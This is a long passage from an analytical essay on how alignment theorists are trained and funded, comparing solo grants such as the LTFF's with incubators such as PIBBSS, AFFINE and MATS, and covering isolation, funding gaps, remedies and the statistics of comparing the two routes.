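PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its organisers think people who study brains, ecosystems, markets or institutions already know things about intelligent behaviour that could help with alignment. The 2022 fellows included about five philosophers, four physicists or complexity scientists, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, three biologists and two economists. They met at two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague, had weekly check-ins, and could work from a shared office in Prague.

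The PIBBSS organisers judged in their own review that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They thought 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to the alignment problem, and that the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Three to five long-term collaborations came out of it. The ranges suggest that the organisers were trying to be honest about their uncertainty, but they did not publish their judgements of individual projects, so nobody else can check them.

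Mentors' assessments were more independent, since they were giving up research time. Ten of the 14 answered a survey, and eight of those said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who thought it strictly better. If the four who did not answer had all thought it worse, the share would fall from 80% to 57%, which would still be a decent result for a first attempt.

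Theory did better than the organisers' other topics. About five fellows worked on agent foundations, in four projects, and about six more worked on complex systems and the nature of minds. These topics made up about half of the projects, and about half of those, which would be four or five, built research momentum. Projects on systems built with today's machine-learning methods had more varied results, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards.

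The organisers attributed this to agent foundations dealing with much the same kinds of question as decision theory, information theory or cognitive science. A philosopher could keep their vocabulary, and PIBBSS needed to apply only "gentle selection pressure" towards questions that mattered for alignment. Someone who wanted to apply evolutionary biology to neural networks had to build a new vocabulary first, and those who succeeded tended to know machine learning already. The organisers also acknowledged that progress in theory affects alignment only indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI systems will behave and ideas about how to specify or inspect them.

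This finding suggests that outsiders can contribute to theory within three months, at least with a mentor and about half the time. It also suggests that the disciplines closest to the field's existing interests are the easiest to bring in, which limits how different the resulting ideas will be. PIBBSS, like Refine, had trouble with more distant disciplines. It attracted many philosophers and physicists but underperformed with legal and political theorists and others from the theoretical social sciences.

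The programme's clearest weakness was its published work. The organisers were fairly happy with the research but thought that too little of it had reached a form other people could read. They suspected that academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers, which take a long time, rather than forum posts, which would have brought criticism sooner. When a reader asked why the review did not link to the research, an organiser said that some projects were continuing, some manuscripts had been submitted to academic venues, some work might be risky to publish, and some projects were only meant to inform the mentor's own work. The organiser offered to show outside evaluators a more detailed evaluation, under some restrictions.

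Refine's five participants published about 25 posts in three months, while PIBBSS, with four times as many people, had little to show publicly when its organisers wrote their review. PIBBSS probably had more promising projects, however. Refine published more partly because it set aside days for publishing, which PIBBSS did not. PIBBSS's organisers planned to do more to encourage early publishing.

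Fellows with little research experience had a harder time, and the organisers became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience. Because mentors were scarce, they were considering a version with fewer of them. They were also considering a programme of six months or more for people who could already work independently. The LTFF, which had contributed $180,200 in June 2022, gave another $100,000 in March 2023 for six more fellows, or about $16,700 each.

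### AFFINE and learning from other participants

The first AFFINE seminar was held at Hostačov, a chateau in the Czech countryside. It ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, according to the EA opportunities listing *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* shows that the organisers first planned for about 35 participants and a March start. A private funder covered the cost of the seminar in February, but the organisers were still raising money for an 11-month fellowship to follow it. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts also invited remote applicants in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*.

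The organisers argued that most programmes expect work within a few months, and that in a field without agreed foundations, people can only deliver that quickly by accepting somebody else's framing of the problem. They also argued that AI systems are improving fastest at clearly stated problems with easily checked answers, so the scarce human skill will be finding the right questions. They wanted to train that skill, and told participants that nobody would judge them on output.

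The approach did not work at first because the participants did not believe the organisers and tried to deliver what they thought the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually solved the problem by asking plainly for ambitious, holistic theory, with no empirical work and nothing anyone could expect to finish in a month.

Participants mostly taught each other. The organisers built an app that collected learning materials and let people mark topics they were willing to explain, so someone who wanted to understand an alternative to expected utility theory, for example, could book a session with a volunteer. The organisers thought that having to explain an idea forces people to reorganise it in their own minds, and that there are too few good mentors for every newcomer to have one. Mentors, including Abram Demski, Kosoy and Vojtěch Kovařík, still gave talks, workshops and individual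 advice. Kosoy and Kovařík had once been solo LTFF grantees.

A month after the seminar, AFFINE's organisers published the results of their own survey:

- Participants would recommend the seminar with an average strength of 9.1 out of 10.
- They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8.0 and on their mental state at 8.1.
- On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

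The organisers did not say how many of the 30 had answered. They wrote that the numbers did not matter, and then that theirs were "really good, actually". For judging research, the first remark is closer to the truth. All five of Refine's participants would also have highly recommended it, but Shimi scored it at zero. High ratings show that participants enjoyed a programme and felt they had learned from it, which may matter a great deal to someone who has been working alone, but not that anyone's ideas improved.

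The organisers said they could not measure what they cared about most, how freely participants came to think, and pointed instead to the number of whiteboards people had filled. It is fair not to expect theorems from a one-month seminar, but requiring no output removes the easiest way to find out whether the programme works. The alternative is to follow participants for several years, and only a few months have passed, so it is too early for that.

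The organisers acknowledged that they had started without a clear mission statement, scheduled too much, and needed a curriculum that began with the hard problems, which is close to what Shimi had concluded about Refine. They also planned to give each participant a mentor as a point of contact. To their surprise, people who wanted to work in governance or public communication found the seminar more useful than governance events they had attended, so the organisers now want to include such people deliberately. They hoped to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026, and still planned a fellowship for longer periods of thinking.

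### MATS as a source of theorists

MATS has probably trained more alignment theorists than the other three programmes together because it is much larger, but its organisers do not appear to have published how many participants did theory. It began with theory in mind, and the LTFF's $316,000 grant of June 2022 was meant to increase the number of alignment theorists by pairing promising applicants with well-known mentors. A participant in the 2021–22 pilot commented on Shimi's retrospective that the pilot had been more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds, which moved towards apprenticeship. The participant had found the pilot's approach helpful but was not sure it was deliberate. Shimi had passed some of Refine's lessons to the MATS organisers, including a short reading list on how untidy scientific progress has usually been, and thought they were starting to give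 participants a broader view of the field than a single mentor's. MATS still offers theory, and its *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* page lists theoretical alignment among the interests of Murfet, a mentor who directs research at Timaeus. When a reader asked Shimi in 2022 for statistics on the conceptual researchers that MATS and similar programmes had produced, he knew of none but guessed that the MATS organisers might have some.

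## What does isolation cost a researcher, and what reduces it?

Researchers who work alone mostly complain that nobody tells them whether their work is any good, and that their income stops when a grant ends. Some love working this way anyway. Almost all of this evidence is personal testimony, because nobody appears to have published a survey of independent alignment researchers.

The closest surveys cover wider groups than researchers who work alone. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers but did not single out those who work alone. According to the announcement *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers*, a doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College planned interviews about obstacles such as lack of feedback, but the announcement gives no findings.

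An organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people for about an hour each, drew up a list of 15 barriers, and then surveyed 37 people, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The 21 people on a technical path rated lack of mentorship highest, at 3.3, and gave lack of feedback 2.5 and lack of collaborators 2.1. The 13 people in governance rated lack of feedback at only 1.2. These groups are small, and the published results do not separate people who worked alone from people with employers, but they suggest that lack of feedback is a bigger barrier for people on a technical path than for people in governance.

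### Criticism that comes late or not at all

Alex Altair spent most of 2022 on alignment theory, mainly trying to work out what optimization is, meaning what it takes for a system to push the world towards some outcomes and away from others. In *My first year in AI alignment*, he wrote that he had no research partner, no mentor and nobody he regularly talked to about his research. He thought he was missing quick checks on his ideas, new ideas from other people and news of opportunities. He also had almost no way to tell how to divide his time between research, mathematics textbooks and learning about neural networks.

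Altair explained the project to people several times. Nobody found a serious fault in it or said they could use it, and the typical response was "huh, neat". That response is hard to interpret, because people might say it about a sound idea they don't need or an idea they haven't thought through. In December he tried using his results on other alignment problems, but the attempt was inconclusive, which he counted as some evidence against the project. A colleague who needed a theory of optimization might have given him a clearer answer about whether the project was useful months earlier.

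Another researcher, who did independent work alongside a doctorate and enjoyed it, described how a solo project usually goes:

1. Someone proposes an idea, and a funder with a general knowledge of alignment finds it plausible enough to pay for.
2. The researcher makes some progress, then meets obstacles that turn out to be larger than expected.
3. They narrow the project, find that it is still too ambitious, and narrow it again to a small part of the original question.
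4. As the grant runs out, they publish the unfinished work, get some kind comments, feel dissatisfied and move on to something else.

Nobody in this story tells the researcher to stop or change course, as a supervisor might at step 2 or 3. The story is one person's impression, though it came after many conversations with people considering independent research.

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, mostly through programming projects and experiments. Two weeks after announcing that he was leaving, he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, when he should have spent the first two years or so learning the basics of machine learning. Later that year he added that moving between areas and starting from scratch each time might also have been a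 mistake. An experienced adviser might well have noticed either problem in the first year.

Working without feedback may also push people out of theory. One independent researcher, who did experimental work, expected people to move towards experiments once they realised how hard this was. Small experiments on the inner workings of neural networks seemed most likely, since tools and good examples already exist. To get some criticism, this researcher imagined an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and wrote notes of their meetings, sometimes with GPT-4 playing the parts. This may help someone notice a neglected consideration, but imaginary colleagues can't know about a relevant result that the researcher has never come across.

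### Income that stops

Grants end, so a solo researcher must start looking for the next one while the current one is running. A theorist with a six-month grant, for example, has 182 days to apply and get an answer before the money runs out. The LTFF's median response time was 29 days and its mean was 54, although the two figures cover different periods. One applicant had heard nothing after about four months.

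| Time to a reply | Latest day to apply | Share of the grant spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days (median) | Day 153 | 16% |
| 54 days (mean) | Day 128 | 30% |
| About 120 days (one applicant) | Day 62 | 66% |

The researcher can keep working while waiting, so these percentages do not measure lost research time. Wentworth, the theorist who lived on LTFF grants, wrote that each application took him about a day, which is less than 1% of six months. Two weeks spent preparing the application and tidying up results would be about 8%.

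The wait limits what a researcher can show. Someone who applies 54 days before their grant ends has about four months of work to describe, and four months of theory may produce little more than notes. Applying only 29 days before the end is risky, because half of the fund's applicants waited longer. To leave time for a refusal and a second application to an equally slow funder, the researcher has to apply by day 74, before the grant is half over. Applying to several funders at once avoids this. A longer grant also helps, since 54 days is only 15% of a year but almost all of a two-month trial grant.

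*My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a researcher who received two months of LTFF money to find out whether the work suited them. After one month they knew they wanted to continue and applied to Lightspeed Grants, which turned them down. While waiting for other replies, they signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent and hoped to win prize money in a machine-learning competition.

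Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and another fund then rejected him. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month. Nine months at that rate, spread over the thirteen months, comes to about $3,500 a month before deductions. The AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on while it ran from March to May 2020.

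Wentworth's gap came at the start, in the year between leaving his job and getting his first grant, when he tried several other things. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to do alignment research would need only a few months. When he wrote his guide, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year, applicants heard back in about a month, and the LTFF was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund. His optimism was reasonable then, but the fund raised its bar about a year later and is now closing.

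Planning is harder in late 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the LTFF's successor won't promise reply times until it can meet them, and that replies will be slower at first. It acknowledges that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a safer job instead. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says Lightcone Commons plans to run rounds about every three months, so an applicant who just misses one could wait a long time unless a single grantor steps in earlier.

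### What self-employment involves

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth wrote that "independent" means "self-employment, and everything that goes with it". He meant that researchers must decide for themselves what to work on, what to prioritize and how to be useful to anyone. He did not discuss tax, insurance or visas.

Möhn had to pay his own social insurance, take time away from research to do his accounts and taxes, and save for periods without a grant. Habryka's rough rule is that a self-employed person needs 20 to 40% more than an employee, which would make Möhn's $5,000 a month worth about as much as an employee's salary of $3,600 to $4,200. A researcher comparing a stipend with a job offer should therefore reduce the stipend by a similar proportion, and reduce it further for the months when there may be no grant.

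None of these accounts covers visas, which could be a serious problem for some people. A visa that depends on a sponsoring employer, such as the American H-1B, generally doesn't let its holder live on a stipend for self-employed work.

### Proving that the work deserves money

Funders and employers can only judge what they can see. Wentworth, summarising Habryka, gave three ways for an applicant to persuade the LTFF:

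- write an application that clearly shows an understanding of the problem and a real research strategy, which few applicants manage
- get a reference from someone the managers know and trust
- have public writing that shows the same understanding and strategy

Wentworth expected most newcomers to need the last of these. His applications took only a day because he had already spent months writing about his ideas, so most of the work of applying is unpaid and done beforehand. Möhn thought he had failed to build relationships as well as to produce results. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers, and for family reasons did not want to move. He missed the best summer schools and conferences and felt he lacked the time and money for the others.

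A software engineer who hoped to become a theorist described another difficulty in 2023. Funders want to see ideas in public, but good ideas about alignment might also help companies build more powerful AI systems. This especially worried the engineer because Wentworth's work on abstraction interested them most. Other projects could show their skills but would take time from research, and the engineer was already tired after a full-time programming job. Someone inside an organisation could show such ideas to colleagues without publishing them.

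Solo work can also leave a researcher with little to show later employers. It doesn't end in a degree, as a doctorate does, so independent researchers have to produce their own evidence of ability. The researcher who described the usual solo project also noticed that people with a research agenda good enough for independent work can often get a job, while people who can't get a job yet may not have the skills to work alone. The researcher thought there were many exceptions, including people whose topic no organisation was working on and people who wanted to live in a particular place. Theorists are probably exceptions more often than experimenters, because fewer organisations employ them.

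Solo work sometimes leads to a good job. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, one of the fund's managers wrote that they believed Anthropic had hired some independent researchers whom the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The manager gave no numbers or names, and the work was experimental. An AI company can immediately see why it needs someone who has built such a tool, but rarely why it needs a theorist who has written definitions.

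### Loneliness and motivation

In the Australian and New Zealand survey, 26 of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing a career in AI safety, including 14 who had felt it often or always. About 83% had felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes. People who feel lonely may be more likely to answer a survey about career obstacles, so the true rates could be lower.

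The trial researcher said that nobody tells you what to work on or whether you have done enough, so taking a day off can make you feel guilty. You may also worry about wasting a donor's money, and friends and family find the work hard to understand. Möhn's motivation suffered more from doubt than from loneliness. He could see whether his software worked, but research always left him wondering if it was useful. He went back to software because he wanted to do something he enjoyed after four years of doing what he thought he should.

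Others found that independent research suited them. The trial researcher called it "fantastic" in the same post that listed its difficulties, mainly because they could work each day on whatever seemed most interesting or important. Wentworth called it an awesome job. Altair said he cared little about status, had far more ideas than time, and found it bizarre to imagine someone handing him a research problem. He still wondered whether working alone was a huge mistake.

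These accounts suggest that people differ greatly in how much company they need, and that isolation can harm someone's research even if they tolerate it well. They give little evidence of how common each experience is. Public accounts probably overstate how well solo work goes, because someone who has a bad year and returns to an old job has little reason to write about it.

Isolation isn't the only cause of distress in the field. When the LTFF gave Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi $40,000 for subsidised therapy and coaching in 2019, Habryka wrote that the fund knew of many people with depression or anxiety, including many full-time employees. One forum writer attributed their loneliness to believing that AI would soon transform the world when the people close to them did not. A shared office might put them near others who held that belief, though it would not change the belief itself.

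### Is a PhD any less isolating?

Critics of the LTFF's caution about solo grants answered that a PhD is also bad for people. One of them linked to a study by Barreira, Basilico and Bolotnyy (2018), in *Graduate Student Mental Health*, which surveyed students in American economics PhD programmes with clinically validated questionnaires. It found that:

- 18% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression and anxiety, more than three times the population average
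- 11% reported suicidal thoughts in a two-week period
- the average student felt lonelier than the average retired American
- only 26% usually or always felt that their work was useful, a feeling that 70% of economics professors and 63% of working-age adults reported

The last of these figures closely matches Möhn's complaint, although he was outside a university.

The journal version of *Graduate Student Mental Health* (Bolotnyy, Basilico and Barreira, 2022) covered eight top-ranked programmes and found moderate or severe symptoms in 24.8% of respondents, more than twice the population average. Only 45.1% of students responded. If none of the others had such symptoms, the share would fall to about 11%. The paper's own conservative lower bounds still suggested higher rates than in the general population.

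Later studies found similar problems. A survey of European economics departments found moderate or severe symptoms in 34.7% of students. Zhang, Fang and Nayga (2025), in *Mental Health of PhD Students in US Agricultural Economics Departments*, surveyed students at 33 universities, about 40% of whom reported symptoms of depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Most of these students recognised their work as meaningful. Alignment researchers often have a strong sense of purpose too, but this finding suggests it may not protect them.

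The critics are right that a PhD isn't a safe alternative, since economists' high rates of distress show that the structure of a doctorate doesn't prevent it. But according to the American Economic Association's *Graduate school and mental health* (2023), the same survey indicated that norms such as working alone and playing down emotional distress may be making things worse. Inside Higher Ed reported that Barreira and his colleagues found that levels of depression and anxiety varied widely between programmes, which suggests that conditions in each programme matter.

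Nobody has given the same questionnaires to independent alignment researchers, so it is unclear whether they or economics students are worse off. Economics students also differ from alignment theorists in training, job prospects and reasons for choosing the work. Both a department and a solo grant can leave a person alone with a problem for months, so it seems sensible for someone who wants to avoid isolation to look closely at the particular department or grant arrangement.

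### Which remedies address which costs

No single remedy addresses all these problems. Nobody has measured the remedies' effects, so the table lists likely effects based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Criticism | Income gaps | Tax and paperwork | Record for funders and employers | Loneliness and motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared office or residency** | Some, if others know the subject | No | No | Little | Yes |
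| **Foresight's hubs** | Some | Only while the grant lasts | No | Some | Yes |
| **Fiscal sponsorship** | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| **Affiliate scheme** | Yes, if staff take part | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| **Regular calls with a senior researcher** | Yes | No | No | Yes, through references | Partly |
| **Part-time entry** | No | Yes | Yes, if an employer handles them | Gives time to build one | Little |
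| **Short trial grant** | Little | No, it brings the next gap closer | No | A little | Limits how long a bad experience lasts |

**Shared offices and residencies** have the best first-hand evidence, though it is thin. The trial researcher spent one month working at home and the next at a desk in a local effective altruism office, and said the office made a big difference. Colleagues made them take breaks, gave them quick feedback, and shared their frustrations and successes. But this is one person's account, and the second month might have gone better anyway because they had more experience.

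Altair found a cheaper substitute for an office. He has had a serious attention problem all his life, and his most effective remedy so far is to pay someone to sit beside him while he works. He hires graduate students with their own computer work to do, pays them the minimum wage, and spends about a fifth of the time explaining his problems to them. He reported that each extra hour he scheduled gave him another hour of research. At an assumed $15 an hour, 20 hours a week would cost about $1,300 a month, which is a lot on a small stipend. The arrangement mainly helps with concentration, because the students aren't there to judge the theory.

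People who live far from any office can meet online. One person who had spent about three years in places with little or no effective altruism community thought online contact was much worse than meeting in person but much better than nothing. A video call about once a month with the same few people had helped them more than reading forums or group chats. A residency might help people form such a group, as the AFFINE seminar seems to have done, but the contacts may not last.

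The Foresight Institute's hubs in San Francisco and Berlin offer researchers funding and a place to work alongside peers. According to the institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, applicants can ask for a grant, office space, computing power or any combination of these. Individuals can apply, and grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute strongly prefers people who will work from a hub in person, because it thinks the value comes from working with peers. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases.

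The hubs would address loneliness directly, but they suit few alignment theorists. In its current call, Foresight favours projects that use AI as their main tool, in areas such as community-owned computing equipment, AI insurance and nanotechnology, and asks for concrete milestones within one to three years. Applications close on 31 October 2026 and review takes about three months, so an applicant whose grant ends in December can't count on a hub to cover the gap. Foresight does not give individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants, who often need it most. It argues for the benefits of working side by side, but gives no evidence in its call of how much past members gained.

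**Fiscal sponsorship** means an existing charity receives and manages money for a person or project without charitable status. Lightcone Commons offers to arrange this for individuals whose work qualifies. It mostly helps donors, who can then support someone through a charity. Researchers may still have to handle their own taxes and insurance unless the sponsor also employs them. Fiscal sponsorship also doesn't give them anyone to talk to about research.

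**Affiliate schemes** give an outside researcher a title, colleagues and sometimes a desk at an organisation that doesn't employ them. Several of the 2019 theory grantees had something similar through their links with MIRI. Such an arrangement could give theorists expert criticism while leaving them free to choose their own questions. Most of the 2019 projects left little public record, so it's unclear whether it worked for them. A theorist with other funding could try a simple version by applying to Foresight for office space alone, which it allows.

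**Regular calls with a senior researcher** address the effect of isolation that matters most for theory. Evan Hubinger gave Adam Shimi about an hour a week, or about 26 hours over a six-month grant. That is little time if it prevents months of wasted work, though doing this for ten people would take a researcher about a quarter of a 40-hour week. The Australian and New Zealand survey shows that technical newcomers want mentors, but not that mentors improve their work.

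Solo researchers can get more from such calls by preparing. The researcher who described the usual solo project recommended writing two or three pages on the project's goal, how it would help, its steps and how it relates to other work, then asking someone more senior whether it seemed worthwhile. Researchers who ask too early get criticism they could have worked out alone, but if they wait too long, they may waste time that the criticism would have saved.

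Some programmes provide calls, an office and a cohort together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* described one that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, and can work in Berkeley with other fellows. But OpenAI asks for letters of reference, so the fellowship does not help people who know nobody in the field. It also prefers work with a strong basis in evidence and expects a substantial output, such as a paper or dataset, in under five months. That would rule out much of the slow conceptual work for which isolation is the greatest problem.

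**Part-time entry** covers income gaps better than any grant, because a salary continues whether or not a funder replies. Steve Byrnes started this way, and Wentworth also wrote on LessWrong and did some research before leaving his job. But it is slow and tiring. Byrnes found it exhausting alongside a full-time job and children, and he struggled to find time to follow the LTFF's advice on improving his application. Wentworth advised people to go full-time by the time they receive a grant, and possibly sooner.

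**Short trial grants** let people find out whether they can work alone. After two months, the trial researcher knew they wanted to continue and had learned to spend less time at the computer and more time thinking with pen and paper. They recommended a two-month trial to anyone considering independent research. But they had no income when the trial ended. A funder could avoid this by paying for three months and promising a decision about further support by the end of the second, leaving the researcher a month to find other work if the answer was no.

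## Can the two routes be compared fairly?

The published records can't show whether solo grants or incubators produce better theory. The two routes took different people, gave them different goals and supported so few of them that chance alone could explain the results. Economists have studied similar questions in other sciences with better methods, and their results are relevant to some of the structural differences between the two routes.

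### Different people and different goals

A fair comparison depends on what the same person would have done without the grant or programme. Nobody can observe that, and the records are little help in estimating it. John Wentworth had left his job a year before his first LTFF grant, so he might have continued for a while without one. Steve Byrnes found money elsewhere after the LTFF rejected him. All five Refine participants said the programme had been more useful than their alternative, but they had to imagine what the alternative would have been like.

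The routes also selected people differently. The LTFF's managers relied on references, public writing and past work, which means many solo theorists had already shown some ability. But programmes may also favour people with a track record. A commenter on Conjecture's retrospective had the impression that SERI MATS recruited almost entirely from communities already interested in AI safety, and strongly favoured applicants with existing work or connections.

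Selection alone can make one route look much better than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five strong candidates eventually produces an important theory, compared with one in a hundred other candidates, and that neither route changes those odds. If 40% of solo grantees but only 10% of incubator participants are strong candidates, the success rates will be 8.6% for solo grants and 2.9% for the incubator. Solo grants would then appear to work about three times as well.

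Nobody knows which way this bias runs in practice. Refine took someone fairly new to the field and two people with deep experience of it. Shimi was looking for unorthodox thinkers, who may be less likely to succeed in the usual ways but more likely to find a new agenda.

Which route looks better can depend on the goal used to judge them. Refine scored 0 out of 5 because Shimi wanted radically different agendas. If the test had been whether the LTFF funded a participant's research within six months of the programme, at least two of the five, Tamsin Leake and Paul Bricman, would have passed. Some solo grantees were trying to write a paper, others to clear up a confusion or prepare for a job, and few were trying to found a new approach.

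The two routes have also been judged after different lengths of time. Shimi gave his verdict a few weeks after Refine ended, while Sempere's review gave grantees at least two years. Vanessa Kosoy has been developing infra-Bayesianism in public since 2020. Good theory may take a decade to recognise, particularly if its value depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Failures are also easier to count among incubator participants than among solo theorists. Refine published the names of its five participants, so anyone can look up what became of them. A solo theorist who gives up after six months gets at most one line in a grant report, and 52 of the LTFF's grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 asked not to be listed at all. People remember the solo theorists who succeeded, so the solo route probably looks better than it should.

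### People who used both routes

Several of the best-known people discussed here took both routes. Wentworth attended MIRI's summer programme, lived on solo grants and then became a mentor at SERI MATS. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had a solo grant three years before he joined Refine. Leake did Refine, then received a solo grant, then founded Orthogonal. Whether Orthogonal counts in favour of incubators or solo grants therefore depends on whether it is credited to the first or the last support she received.

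Shimi had a solo grant before he set up Refine. If solo grants get credit for everything their recipients did later, they also get credit for Refine and all its results.

These movements suggest that the routes work partly as stages of one career. Someone may need a cohort to learn the problem, then a grant to work on it, then a programme to pass on what they found. Comparing the routes' separate records would miss any benefit that comes from taking them in that order.

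### What so few people can show

Refine's result of zero successes among five participants is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If each participant had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any true success rate up to about 45%, though a rate that high is implausible.

When success is rare, results from small cohorts are almost uninformative. If one theorist in twenty succeeds by either route, a cohort of five will contain no successes 77% of the time. Even at one in ten, it will contain none 59% of the time.

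The solo record has the same problem. Wentworth, Kosoy and Alex Turner are three of the 26 people listed as funded for theory in the LTFF's public reports up to April 2023. Counting only those three as successes gives a success rate of 11.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 30%. If Refine's five participants had the same chance of success, there would be a 54% chance that all of them would fail. The two records are consistent with the routes being equally good, and also with one being several times better than the other.

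Statisticians can work out how many people a useful comparison would need. The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 2% and 5%, that is 7.85 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 people.

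| Success rate by one route | Success rate by the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |

The first row requires 1,170 people doing theory across the two groups, but the LTFF made about 820 grants of all kinds in nine years. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund made 17 theory grants, or about 13 a year. At that pace, it would take 46 years to fill one group. Filling the other would take 117 incubator cohorts the size of Refine's.

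A comparison of a hundred or so people could still show whether one route is four times better than the other, because large differences are much easier to detect. It could not show whether one route is twice as good, which a funder would also care about.

### What a month of research costs

A funder also needs to know what each route costs, and the records rarely give this in comparable units. The LTFF paid some solo theorists almost nine times as much a month as others. If Refine cost about $47,000 per participant, that is about $15,600 a month, or roughly five times the stipend, with the rest going on housing, travel, offices and staff. The cost of a solo grant also leaves out unpaid help, such as the hours that colleagues spend commenting on drafts.

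Suppose a solo theorist costs $5,000 a month for a year and has a 5% chance of success. Each success then costs $1.2 million on average. An incubator participant costs $47,000 for three months and then needs the same year of funding to develop the idea, for a total of $107,000. The incubator would have to raise the success rate to about 9% to match the solo route's cost per success. Confirming such a difference would take more than 600 people in each group, so funders may have to decide without knowing whether the incubator reached that rate.

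### Funding people for longer

Medical research offers a much larger natural experiment in how to fund scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, mostly pays for specified projects. Its standard grant typically lasts three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, funds individual scientists and lets them change direction. It usually appoints them for five years and renews most of them at least once. Those it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

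Mario Capecchi's experience illustrates the problem with project grants. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. We can't tell from his story how many people took the same risk and failed.

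The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. A simple comparison with other scientists would have been unfair, because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding. The economists dealt with this in three steps:

1. They chose as a comparison group 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and still relied mainly on the NIH.
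2. They calculated how likely each scientist was to be appointed, given their earlier high-impact papers, funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI appointees, and dropped 49 people who had no good match, leaving 417.
3. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that any fixed difference in talent would cancel out.

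By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% of their field and year by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. A funder who believes in hits-based giving would hope for this pattern. It is hard to explain if HHMI had simply picked the best scientists, who should have had fewer failures.

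The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. The first review was also lenient, as HHMI intended. Output during the first term had no detectable effect on whether a scientist kept the appointment, but output during the second term did have an effect.

This study comes closest to isolating the effects of how soon a researcher must show results and how closely those results must match a plan. Its findings favour Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument for paying people for years without a detailed proposal. But HHMI also gave its scientists unusually good criticism. A panel of eminent outsiders reviewed each scientist at renewal, and the scientists met the other investigators every year. Because HHMI provided freedom, time and feedback together, the study can't separate their effects, and it doesn't support the version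 of Benson-Tilsen's proposal that leaves out evaluation.

There are other reasons for caution. HHMI scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH's grantees. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges had picked people who were about to branch out anyway. They also warned that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that feedback quality might fall if the programme grew. An HHMI investigator typically runs a laboratory of 10 to 25 people and has already had a major success, unlike a newcomer writing alone about agency.

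Both of these schemes are long, which may be the most relevant fact for alignment. A six-month solo grant is a small fraction of even the NIH's supposedly short cycle, and Refine lasted only three months. If life scientists with laboratories and established methods needed four years to show the benefits of freedom, judging a theorist after three months reveals very little.

### Losing a supervisor

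Doctoral students at strong departments tend to have better careers, but strong students also choose strong departments. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, separated the department's effect from the students' own ability by studying the Nazi dismissal of professors, which was unrelated to that ability. In April 1933 the government ordered universities to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" staff. Within two years it had driven out 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors (18.3%), including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

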